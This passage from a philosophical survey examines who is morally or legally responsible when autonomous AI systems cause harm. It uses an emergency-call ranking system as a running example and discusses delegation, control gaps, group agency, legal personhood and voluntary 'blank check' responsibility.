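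When only one partner is capable of moral responsibility, that partner is responsible. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and will step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible.

Nyholm uses two crashes from 2016 to show that the person in charge may be the user or the maker. After a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. After a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, depending on who was supervising the car. He suggests asking who could have stopped the car, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to monitor it, and who understood roughly how it worked.

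These questions may point to different people. In the emergency-call case, a man died because a learning system ranked his call too low. The dispatcher could override the ranking, the managers could switch the system off, and the developer understood it best. de Jong (2019) argues in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that gaps are still a worry when several people are involved but aren't clearly collaborating. Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between a car's owner, who chooses the destination, and the company that decides how the car drives there. He also accepts that real gaps could arise if people completely lost control of a machine.

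Some supervision also comes too late. If the developer updates the ranking system after the man's death, the update affects only later callers. To blame the developer for his death, we would have to show that it should have made the update sooner, which is again a tracing argument.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise these machines but denies that people and machines act together. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people go for a walk together only if each intends that they both go, their plans fit together, and they both know this. A self-driving car only has to head for the destination while the passenger uses it to get home, which requires no such intention.

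Köhler therefore treats these machines as instruments and points out that we already use some instruments that act for themselves, such as guard dogs. A trainer has to train the dog properly, check that the training worked and warn the buyer about the risks. The buyer has to protect bystanders and avoid using the dog where the risk is too high. Köhler thinks the rules for AI should be even stricter, because designers have much more control over a program than trainers have over a dog. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well what a badly trained one might do. Nobody has comparable experience with a new ranking system, so it is harder to say what its users should have known.

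Köhler distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. Sometimes nobody can predict what a system will do. This doesn't matter for a chess program, but it would be reckless to use an armed robot that unpredictable. In other cases, the system is reliable but nobody can completely rule out a harmful mistake. This is true of every risky instrument, and whether anyone is responsible depends on how likely and serious the harm was and how much care people took. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, he thinks the harm is an accident and there is no responsibility gap.

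### Responsibility through delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) tries to explain how people can be responsible for harm that they didn't foresee and weren't negligent about. In one of her examples, Jacinta is travelling to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. Shadows from the trees delay the car's sensors. The car prompts her to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and the car injures the child.

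Porter thinks the injury is morally attributable to the people who delegated the driving to the car, meaning that others can fairly judge them for it. A person who delegates a task authorises a substitute to do it in her name, so what the substitute does is as attributable to her as if she had done it herself. Just starting something isn't enough, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

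Delegating a task normally means giving up some control over how it gets done, so Porter treats delegation as an exception to the control and knowledge conditions. This develops her earlier work with Habli and colleagues in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, where they considered what happens to responsibility when it presupposes control.

For Porter, the decision to delegate has three levels. Jacinta hands over the driving, regulators approve the car, and engineers set the limits within which it operates. Porter attributes the injury to people at every level. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, focus on the user instead. They argue that something can have the freedom to act only if it can recognise other people's freedom and take the blame for violating their rights. Machines can't do this, so a machine acts on a right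 that its user has lent it. This account fits Jacinta's case fairly well. It fits the emergency line less well, because the dispatcher uses the ranking but may have had no say in adopting it.

Someone can be open to judgement without being to blame, but Porter sets a demanding standard for avoiding blame. People must not be negligent, they must consider moral questions such as whether the risk falls unfairly on those exposed to it, and their purpose must be good enough to justify the risk. If Jacinta used the car only for convenience, she would be to blame for the injury even though she wasn't negligent.

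This seems too strict. If Jacinta drove herself, she would also put pedestrians at risk for the sake of her shopping. If the car is a safer driver than she is, it is odd to blame her more for using it than for driving. Porter answers that being injured by a machine that no human can properly control is a different kind of harm. That may be true, but most pedestrians would presumably prefer the smaller risk.

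Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the humans who decide to use force remain responsible for it. But he adds that commanders may also have "dirty hands" if they refuse to use AI that could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian harm.

### Is there too much responsibility?

If Porter is right, a single injury can be attributable to many people. This fits Kiener's claim that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, since when more people are involved in a harm, more of them may have to answer for it. In the emergency line example, the developer, the managers and the dispatcher may all owe the man's family an explanation.

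This is more convincing for answerability than for blame, because many people can be answerable for a harm that is nobody's fault. Kiener's blameless lorry driver still had to answer to the child's parents. If ten people had been involved in the same way, the parents could demand an explanation from each of them, and still nobody would be to blame.

Tigard argued in 2021 that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap, because our practice of holding one another responsible is flexible enough to include new technologies. The practice does change, but its flexibility doesn't show that somebody deserves blame, because the changes could also lead us to blame people who don't deserve it.

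The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that believers in responsibility gaps need to say more about when the gaps occur and why they matter. The question of when they occur is reasonable, because even Matthias's learning lift isn't a clear example of one.

### Gaps in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp proposed in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that the real problem is a control gap, and they developed the idea in their 2024 paper. The idea relies on moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A ranking system doesn't have this ability, but its designers can make it behave as if it did, for example by programming it to prioritise people who are about to die. There is a control gap when the control a system has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate.

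How much control an agent should have depends on the risk to other people. A drunk driver has a control gap because the risk he creates is unacceptable, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober driver who has a blameless accident has no control gap, because the risk that remains when people drive carefully is acceptable.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this would make a machine acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher. We might forgive flaws that are part of being human but expect machines not to have them.

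On their view, the people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to prevent control gaps or close them. They describe four ways to do this, which could apply to the emergency line as follows:

| Method | What it involves | On the emergency line |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Making the system able to understand and respond to moral reasons | Not an option for a simple ranking system |
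| Meaningful human control | Making sure that operators understand the system and can correct it for the right reasons | Show dispatchers why a call ranks low, and give them time to override it |
| Safety engineering | Adding barriers that prevent harm or limit it | Send a second ambulance automatically if a low-ranked caller gets worse |
| Social control | Restricting where and how the system operates | Require regular tests by an outside body |

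This approach has the advantage of giving people something to do before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't settle who is to blame afterwards. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that any control gap in a machine must result from its enablers failing in their duty, and that the enablers are in principle to blame. Whether this is true depends on what "risk" means.

Suppose the ranking system changes in a way that nobody could have detected and starts to miss half of all heart attacks without chest pain. If "risk" means the actual chance of harm, the system has a serious control gap, but its enablers did nothing wrong. This is close to the situation that worried Matthias. If "risk" means the chance that people could reasonably have estimated, there is no control gap, even though the system misses half of these heart attacks.

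### The emergency call with careless testing

Suppose the developer warned the hospital service that the system could get worse at recognising rare conditions, and recommended monthly tests. The managers ran two tests and then cancelled the rest to save money. In the fourth month, the system began to miss heart attacks without chest pain, and the man died in the seventh month.

Tracing works well here because the managers knew what kind of harm could occur and could easily have checked for it. The cancelled tests would have revealed the problem in time. The managers couldn't control how the system ranked the man's call on the day, but they are to blame for his death in the same way as a drunk driver who can't brake in time. The dispatcher has a good excuse if she had no reason to doubt the ranking.

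But if the system had gone wrong only the day before the man called, a monthly test would probably have missed the problem. The managers would have been just as careless, but their carelessness wouldn't have caused his death. We could blame them for cancelling the tests but not for the death. This distinction matters little on Himmelreich's view, since he holds people responsible for the risks they take, but it might matter a lot to the man's family.

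### The emergency call with every reasonable precaution

Now suppose the service tests the system every week, including on heart attacks without chest pain, and trains its dispatchers to override the ranking. It also has good evidence that the system is better than the nurses who used to rank the calls. Out of every 1,000 heart attacks, the nurses ranked 30 too low and the system ranks 20 too low.

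The system correctly ranks 22 of the 30 patients the nurses would have missed, but it misses 12 they would have caught, including the man who died.

This is the hard case, because tracing leads back to a decision, but it was a good one. The managers could foresee that some people would be worse off with the new system, and they chose it because more people would be better off. The sceptics' views have different implications for what happened:

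| View | What it implies about the man's death |
|---|---|
| Lauwaert and Oimann | The managers knowingly took the risk, so they are candidates for blame. |
| Köhler | It was an accident, and nobody is responsible. |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Nobody is to blame if the risk was acceptable. |
| Himmelreich | Whoever ordered the system's use must answer for taking the risk. |
| Porter | The death is attributable to everyone who delegated, but they aren't to blame if their purpose justified the risk. |
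| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against such a death must answer for it. |

Blaming the managers seems wrong, because they made the emergency line safer and took proper care. If knowingly taking a risk were enough for blame, they would also have been to blame if they had kept the nurses, who made more mistakes. Köhler's view that the death was an accident is more plausible.

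A believer in responsibility gaps can answer that this differs from an ordinary accident, such as a branch falling on someone, because a system with an accurate description of the man's symptoms compared his needs with other people's and put those people first. Like the relatives of the war dead in Sparrow's argument, his family could reasonably ask who decided that he should wait, and why.

They can add that these cases may become common. Some of the nurses' 30 mistakes were probably careless, and those patients' families had someone to blame. If all 20 of the system's mistakes are accidents, people will still die because of bad rankings, but nobody will be to blame.

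Sceptics can reply that it is good to have fewer blameworthy deaths if there are also fewer deaths overall. They can add that a conscientious nurse might easily miss a heart attack without chest pain, and she wouldn't be to blame either. When a machine makes a mistake that a careful person could have made, replacing the person hasn't created a responsibility gap.

This reply doesn't work as well when no careful person would have made the mistake. In another of Porter's examples, a robot in a care home wrenches an elderly man's shoulders while helping him to stand, because he expressed his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower was running outside. Suppose the emergency system ranked the caller too low because of a lawnmower in the background. A nurse who ignored the caller's symptoms for that reason would be grossly negligent. So if nobody is responsible here, the case passes Himmelreich's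 test for a gap, in which we imagine a human in the machine's place.

A sceptic could say the test is misleading. The nurse would be to blame because she showed a shocking lack of concern for a dying man. The system isn't capable of concern, and the people behind it showed plenty. If blame is a response to someone's disregard for others, nothing here calls for blame, so there is no gap. But if a sufficiently bad decision can call for blame whatever attitude lies behind it, there is a gap.

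Even if nobody is to blame, the service may still owe the family something. Filler, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, says that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil can't escape responsibility for the "moral remainder". The managers used no violence, but their choice left some callers worse off, including this man. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* argues that attitudes such as resentment have an important role in how victims can make sense of this kind of harm.

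Even if the managers had done nothing wrong, they could explain why they adopted the system, admit that the nurses would probably have ranked his call correctly, and find out whether background noise was affecting other calls. If the family still wanted someone to blame, people who believe in responsibility gaps and people who doubt them would both have to say that there was nobody, but they would disagree about whether the family had been right to expect someone.

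## The view that machines or human-machine groups can be responsible

Some philosophers think that when careful people run a system properly and it still does something terrible, the machine itself could be responsible, or the organisation that includes it. Their main reason is that people already hold companies responsible, even though companies aren't human beings. Sceptics about responsibility gaps usually have to call the harm in such cases an accident.

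### Companies as a model

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) compares AI systems with group agents, which are organised groups that pursue goals of their own, such as companies, courts and states. Economists explain what a firm does by assuming it wants profit and has beliefs about its market. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a good though provisional reason to think it is one. Pedestrians in a street don't qualify, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

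An agent in this sense needs only beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that even a thermostat can qualify. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must meet three further conditions. The last column of the table applies them to the ranking system in the emergency-call case.

| Condition | How a company can meet it | The ranking system |
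|---|---|---|
| Moral agency: it can judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgement | Through an ethics committee or compliance department whose findings change what the company does | Fails. It sorts calls by patterns in past data. |
| Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make that judgement, or can get it | Through its staff and records | Doubtful. It has the caller's symptoms but no idea why a delay would be wrong. |
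| Control: it can choose between its options | Through its board and managers | Perhaps. It can move a call up or down. |

List still holds the people involved responsible to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorised or designed the system. But he sees no guarantee that their responsibility will add up to what we would expect of a human who had done the same thing. He also thinks AI systems are more separate from people than companies are, because a company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may run with little or no human input.

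A shortfall in human responsibility doesn't prove that something else is responsible. In his 2019 chapter, List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. It would be silly to blame the crowd just because nobody else is to blame. So a machine is responsible only if it meets the three conditions itself. In 2021 List claimed only that electronic hardware is no barrier in principle to meeting them, not that any machine did.

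List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This is a good objection if the aim is to transfer blame, because a director who agrees in advance to pay for the ranking system's mistakes doesn't become guilty of them by signing a contract.

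### A decision that most of the reviewers opposed

Group agents also matter because a group can decide something that most of its members reject. Suppose three reviewers advise the hospital service on whether to deploy the ranking system. The service's rule is to deploy it if most reviewers think the rankings are accurate enough and most think dispatchers can catch the worst mistakes.

| | Accurate enough? | Can dispatchers catch the worst mistakes? | Would this reviewer deploy it? |
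|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no, but the rules say deploy |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the service deploys the system. A direct vote on deployment would have failed two to one.

List points out that a democratic group that follows the majority on each of several connected questions can't be sure of staying consistent. Here the majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so any consistent rule would have the service overrule the majority on at least one question. He concludes that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members.

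If the caller then dies, Reviewers B and C can each say they opposed deployment. Reviewer A supported it, but she couldn't have brought it about without a yes from each of the others. No single reviewer seems responsible for the whole decision, but at least A bears some responsibility, because she got the result she wanted. A case in which all three reviewers opposed deployment would need a third question, as in the example of the committee that cut pay although every member was against it.

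Philip Pettit, who used that example, calls this the problem of no hands. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are too quick. In a later article, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions together lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. On their account, someone is responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

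- **Agency:** she can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong.
- **Causal contribution:** her action was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
- **Avoidance:** she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

Reviewer B made a causal contribution, because the system would have failed on accuracy without her vote. She could also have voted no on both questions. That would have misreported her opinion about accuracy, but it would have blocked a deployment she thought was unsafe. Braham and van Hees regard such strategic voting as a reasonable alternative. If they are right, all three reviewers are responsible and there is no void, and the same is true of the pay-cut committee.

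If the reviewers have a duty to answer each question honestly, none of them had a permissible alternative. On a strict reading, then, none is responsible, not even Reviewer A, who wanted the deployment. That is hard to accept if she reached her opinions carelessly. Also, Reviewers B and C could have answered honestly and still told the managers that most of the panel thought the system was unsafe.

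In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) prove that strategic voting removes every void when a yes to any question can only count in favour of the decision, but that voids can arise under other rules. For example, suppose three reviewers mark a system on three tests, and the service holds a discussion only if the overall results are mixed. All three want a discussion, so each passes the system on two tests and fails it on one. But each fails it on a different test, so the system passes every test by two votes to one and there is no discussion.

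Each of the three reviewers cast the ballot with the best chance of getting a discussion, but their combined votes prevented one. If the other two reviewers vote at random, a mixed ballot gives an 81% chance of a discussion, while passing the system on every test gives only 56%.

Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can't guarantee all of the following:

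- No single person can dictate the outcome.
- Someone is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- Everyone who is responsible for some feature is responsible for the same features.

They would give up the last of these. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides it for Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, and Charlie doesn't. A member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but she isn't responsible for hiring a man. So even when there is no void, we may know that someone is responsible without knowing what she is responsible for.

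All of this assumes the voters are people. If an AI system took Reviewer C's place, its vote would count just as much, but the system would fail the agency condition unless it could tell right from wrong. Reviewers A and B could still be responsible. If AI systems took all three places, we would have to look outside the panel for responsibility.

### Groups of people and machines

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox assigns responsibility to the group as a whole. He starts with the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk. Many people made mistakes, but each may bear fairly little blame. He thinks only the group, in this case the British state, is fully to blame for the catastrophe.

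Groups like this will increasingly include AI agents as well as people. Storrs-Fox thinks that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which is why we don't think a dog is guilty when it dirties the carpet. A group gets this grasp from its human members, and keeps it when AI agents take over some of the jobs. But to be culpable for a particular action, the group must also have been able to apply that grasp to the action. He thinks this requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about, and warns that mixed groups will often not meet this requirement.

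Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group agent of their own, in which case we couldn't blame them as a smaller group, even if that might seem simpler. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, aren't a group agent, because they don't coordinate or share goals apart from everybody else. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI wouldn't make them one.

If a mixed group meets the conditions, it can be responsible for what its AI members do, since their actions are also the group's. Storrs-Fox therefore suggests that, as far as possible, AI agents should act only as members of such groups. On the emergency line, this would favour keeping a dispatcher who can override the ranking, rather than letting the system send ambulances by itself. But a dispatcher with only seconds to decide may not be enough, because it is doubtful that the group's moral understanding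 affects a call nobody has time to think about.

Blaming the group works best when many people in an organisation each share a little of the carelessness. Suppose the developer's warnings went to one department, the test results to another, and nobody had the job of comparing them. Each employee might have a decent excuse, but the service would still be to blame for being so badly organised.

Holding the human-machine group responsible works much less well when everybody took care and the organisation was well run. A group can be fit to be held responsible without being at fault. If the service took every reasonable precaution, the group has the same excuse as its members, and including the machine in the group doesn't add any wrongdoing.

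Some authors avoid this problem by changing what responsibility requires. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* describes a November 2025 paper in which the philosopher Noh argues that humans and AI should share responsibility for harm caused by AI. Noh objects that the usual requirements, such as intention and free will, make it practically impossible to hold either responsible. This is a reason to change the requirements, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame under the old ones.

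Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, also study the whole system of people and machines but deny that AI has moral properties of its own. They would trace what each part contributed to an outcome by looking at that part's function, meaning its role and which other parts it supplied with input. For the emergency line, investigators could use this method to find whether the mistake came from the call data, the learning method or the dispatchers' rules. They would then know what to fix, and could ask separately whether anyone involved had been careless.

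### Gunkel's challenge to the idea of a mere tool

The philosopher David Gunkel questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that a machine is only an instrument and that responsibility always belongs to whoever makes or uses it. In an article on responsible robotics, first published in 2017, he discusses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers couldn't have predicted its moves or played them themselves. He also discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was posting racist messages within a day of its release. On the instrumental view, people deserve the credit for AlphaGo's moves and the blame for Tay's messages, but it isn't obvious which people.

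Gunkel considers three responses. We could insist that machines are tools whatever they do, give some of the responsibility to the machines, or spread it over networks of people and machines. He thinks each has drawbacks. Treating machines as tools is simple but may hold people responsible for what they couldn't foresee, while spreading responsibility widely can make it easy for everyone to blame somebody else. He concludes that we have to choose among the three, because the facts about machines don't determine which one to adopt.

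Gunkel's examples show that "tool" is a poor description of some machines, but it doesn't follow that those machines are responsible. Guard dogs, Köhler's example, act for themselves, and we still blame careless trainers and owners. Microsoft could have guessed that people online would try to teach a chatbot to say offensive things, so Tay looks like an ordinary case of poor precautions. AlphaGo is a better example for Gunkel, but it is about credit, and nobody was hurt.

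### Understanding, punishment and design

The most common objection to blaming machines is that they don't understand what they are doing. Floridi makes a similar point when he calls programs accountable but not responsible. Many philosophers add that real moral understanding requires consciousness.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that consciousness is neither enough for responsibility nor necessary for it. Young children are conscious but not held responsible, and we blame companies for dumping sewage in rivers even though companies aren't conscious. The example of children doesn't help much, since the objection is only that consciousness is necessary. The example of companies is better, but a critic can answer that a company's understanding comes from its members. According to Courtenage, the philosopher Stephanie Collins takes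 this position. She thinks companies can be responsible because some of their human members can be aware that they are doing wrong, and that a machine has no such members.

List instead asks whether an agent is "conversable", Pettit's term for one that we can challenge with moral reasons and that can justify itself in reply. He thinks it doesn't matter whether people or circuits make this possible. Such machines were hypothetical when he wrote. Chatbots now discuss moral reasons fluently and often change their answers when someone objects, so it is harder to say that no machine comes close. However, the ranking system can't produce a justification, and when a machine can produce a good one, that doesn't show that the reasons it gives guided its choice.

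Sparrow objects that machines can't suffer, so punishing them makes no sense. Courtenage thinks this relies on too narrow an idea of punishment. A company doesn't experience paying a fine, yet we fine and boycott companies. But these penalties work largely because they matter to people, such as shareholders who lose money and managers who worry about their jobs. If a court fined the ranking system, the fine would matter only to whoever had to pay it. Withdrawing the system's licence would protect later callers, as recalling a faulty car protects drivers, but neither punishes the machine.

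Courtenage rejects these objections but has one of his own. Suppose someone secretly manipulates a woman's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything except harming her neighbour. She does what she wants, but she isn't responsible, because the manipulator chose her wants. Courtenage thinks designers do much the same to machines. People also design companies, but a company's human members make their own free choices, and he thinks this is enough for the company to remain responsible.

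He allows an exception for a machine whose design is so general that it hardly influences what the machine chooses. This could be an important exception, because Matthias was worried about machines whose makers didn't determine what they would do. But a machine isn't free just because its design hardly influences its choices. If the ranking system got its priorities from whatever happened to be in the call data, nobody manipulated it, but it didn't choose those priorities either.

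A more practical worry is that blaming machines would protect their owners. A hospital manager, for example, might find it convenient to say that the system was at fault. List shares this worry and says nobody should be able to escape punishment just because "the algorithm did it". But he argues, correctly as a point about morality, that a machine's responsibility wouldn't absolve the people who designed, approved or ran it, just as a company's responsibility doesn't absolve its directors.

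Companies are separate legal persons partly to protect their shareholders, who normally can't lose more than they invested. If an AI system could also be a legal person with debts of its own, its owner might give it a dangerous job and very little money. List proposes requiring assets, guarantees or insurance so that victims can collect compensation.

### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties under the law, for example by owning property, making contracts or being sued. In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Supporters compared this status to that of companies. Critics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, said that manufacturers were trying to avoid responsibility for their own machines.

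List thinks legal personhood can be justified without supposing that the legal person matters morally. The law lets a university sign contracts because this helps it educate people, not because anyone owes it respect for its own sake. He would give AI systems legal rights only if this served the interests of humans and perhaps other living creatures. In 2021, he suspected that such rights would not serve those interests while AI systems had only limited autonomy.

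The 2025 paper *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, some of which a community could give to an AI system without the rest. For example, it might be possible to sue a trading agent without letting it own a house. On this view, communities confer personhood rather than discover it, so the useful question is which obligations to give to which systems.

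Di Stasio and colleagues discuss a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Susanne Beck to define a robot's legal person as the combined legal responsibilities of its users, sellers, producers and other parties. A victim could then deal with one legal person instead of working out which company made which part. Di Stasio and colleagues object that this combines things that should be judged separately, such as a designer's choices, a tight budget and a customer's misuse. Their objection matters more for finding out who was careless than for compensating the victim.

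Some American lawmakers have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred AI, animals and features of the environment from personhood in 2022, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. In September 2026, James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI can't be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability. According to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026), the aim is that nobody should avoid criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime.

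Such laws leave more unresolved when nobody intended the harm. A ban on AI personhood prevents the dead caller's family from suing the ranking system, but it doesn't establish whether the developer or the managers did anything wrong.

Being a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient for being morally responsible. A newborn baby is a legal person but isn't responsible for anything. Slave laws denied people many of the rights of legal persons, but those people were no less capable of moral responsibility. If a machine ever came to understand moral reasons and act on them, it could be morally responsible even in a state like Idaho, which bans legal personhood for AI.

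A community also cannot make something blameworthy by treating it as a person. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children and had them executed. The pigs had a kind of legal standing, and the verdicts may have comforted some of the parents, but hardly anyone now thinks the pigs deserved to be executed. The pragmatic approach is therefore much more convincing about who should pay, keep records or appear in court than about who deserves blame. A legislature could make the ranking system a legal person and require it to carry insurance. The caller's family might then be compensated sooner, but the change would not give the system any more understanding of his death.

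## Accepting responsibility voluntarily, or accepting the gap

When a careful organisation runs a machine well and the machine still kills someone, perhaps no person, group or machine deserves the blame. Some philosophers think someone should then take responsibility voluntarily. Others think we should sometimes leave this responsibility gap open, and a few of them see advantages in doing so.

The emergency-call case is a good test of both ideas in the version where everyone took every reasonable precaution. The system ranked a dying man's call too low, but it made 20 such mistakes in every 1,000 heart attacks, compared with 30 for the nurses it replaced.

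### Signing a blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) respond to Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons. They agree that an army can't fairly pick an officer to blame or meaningfully punish the machine. But they think Sparrow overlooked the possibility of an officer agreeing beforehand to take the blame for whatever the weapons do, even if nothing else connects her to it. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

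They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. The commander gets the prestige of a high position and in return gives up some of her freedom by agreeing to answer for events she can't predict. She also gets the praise if the weapons behave admirably. If nobody is willing to sign, the army shouldn't deploy the weapons.

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend the proposal to all autonomous robots. They compare it with the alternatives by asking who starts the process, and when:

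| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people choose the person | Framing | Scapegoat |

A fifth option is to pretend the robot itself can be guilty. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to eliminating illiteracy by acting as if illiterate people weren't people.

They think only the blank check, in which someone accepts responsibility in advance, is just. Framed people and scapegoats never agreed to take responsibility. A martyr asks to be punished for something she had no part in, like a Hollywood celebrity asking to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. She also comes forward too late to prevent the harm, whereas someone who has to sign before the robot is switched on has a reason to test it thoroughly.

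For the emergency line, the service's chief executive might accept responsibility in writing before the system is installed. After the man's death, she would have to tell his family that she had vouched for the system, and accept their blame and some punishment. Champagne and Tonkens don't specify the punishment, though their earlier article mentions loss of office, fines and prison.

Here, though, the rule gives the executive an incentive to choose the more dangerous option. Champagne and Tonkens picture a robot that may never hurt anyone, so the person who accepts responsibility may never have to answer for anything. But if the line takes 1,000 heart attack calls a year, she can expect the machine to make about 20 mistakes in the first year. If she kept the nurses, she could expect about 30, but she wouldn't have accepted responsibility for those.

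Champagne and Tonkens consider the worry that their proposal would make people too cautious. They reply that less autonomous robots might offer most or all of the same benefits. The service could, for example, install a version that stopped learning on delivery. That would be a good solution if this version worked as well, but if it didn't, patients would be worse off because of the executive's caution.

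The ranking system may also not be the kind of machine they have in mind. In 2013, they were concerned with robots that could choose their own goals, and said that people could be held responsible for every military robot then in existence. The ranking system doesn't choose its own goals either, so on that definition nobody needs to sign a blank check for it, and the ordinary rules about fault apply.

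### Can someone become blameworthy by agreeing to it?

Kiener objects that consent can't create blame. If the executive was careless, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything, and if she wasn't, there is nothing to blame her for even if she signed.

Champagne and Tonkens reply that the executive has some connection to the harm, because the robot couldn't have acted if she hadn't vouched for it. They call this "indirect fault" and think it is enough when no other kind of fault is available. She also knew that an autonomous robot might do something terrible, even if she couldn't know what.

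This shows that she took a risk, but not that she was wrong to take it. If the risk was reckless, we can blame her in the ordinary way. If it was reasonable, she isn't at fault just because it depended on her. A regulator who approves a good vaccine isn't at fault for its rare side effects, even though nobody would have suffered them without her approval.

Champagne and Tonkens's own example of parents who guarantee a grown child's mortgage suggests a better way to think about vouching. If the child stops paying, the parents owe the bank money, but they haven't done anything wrong. In the same way, the executive can take on a duty to explain the death, compensate the family and fix the system, but accepting that duty can't make her guilty.

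Another objection is that volunteers would become scapegoats. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal links a person to a harm in the same way scapegoating does, but they think the person's consent makes the choice fair. Consent does make a real difference when it is free, but a junior manager who must sign to keep her job doesn't have much choice, and a company could pay someone to sign everything without giving them any authority.

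They answer that anyone who forces another person to sign should be responsible instead. They also expect most signers to be prominent people, at least while autonomous robots are rare and expensive. A safer rule would allow only someone with the power to delay or cancel the system to sign for it. The signer still wouldn't deserve blame for a harm that wasn't her fault, but she wouldn't be standing in for somebody more powerful.

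### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener thinks people can take on responsibility at will, as long as this means answerability and not blame. He models this on promising. If I promise to help you move house, I owe you my help just because I said so. Similarly, someone who was involved with a machine can make herself answerable to its victims by telling them that she will answer for what it did. She then owes them an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, attention to how they are coping, and steps to stop it happening again.

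Kiener thinks it matters to victims that somebody owes them an explanation, rather than merely offering one out of kindness. Owing it acknowledges that the harm was more than a natural misfortune. It also gives victims some control, because they can insist on the explanation or decline it, whereas a volunteer could stop answering them whenever it became inconvenient.

Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, Kiener thinks people can voluntarily accept responsibility after the harm as well as before it. The example of the Hollywood celebrity doesn't count against him, because he allows only people involved in developing or using the system to volunteer. A more serious problem is that nobody may want to. Kiener accepts this and suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs.

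This is similar to a blank check without the punishment. It suits the emergency line much better because the executive could reasonably agree to answer for 20 mistakes a year, though hardly anyone would agree to be punished for that many.

Kiener's later claim of an abundance of responsibility suggests that several people already have to answer for the man's death. If so, someone who volunteers to take responsibility adds less. But a volunteer could still be useful, because the family would know whom to call.

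### Moral entanglement

Kiener mostly leaves it up to people whether to take responsibility. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that they often ought to, even when they aren't to blame. One example is Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through no fault of his own. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret". A bystander can be sorry that the child died, but the driver is sorry that *he* killed the child, and he will probably want to make amends. We would think less of him if he felt only what the bystander felt.

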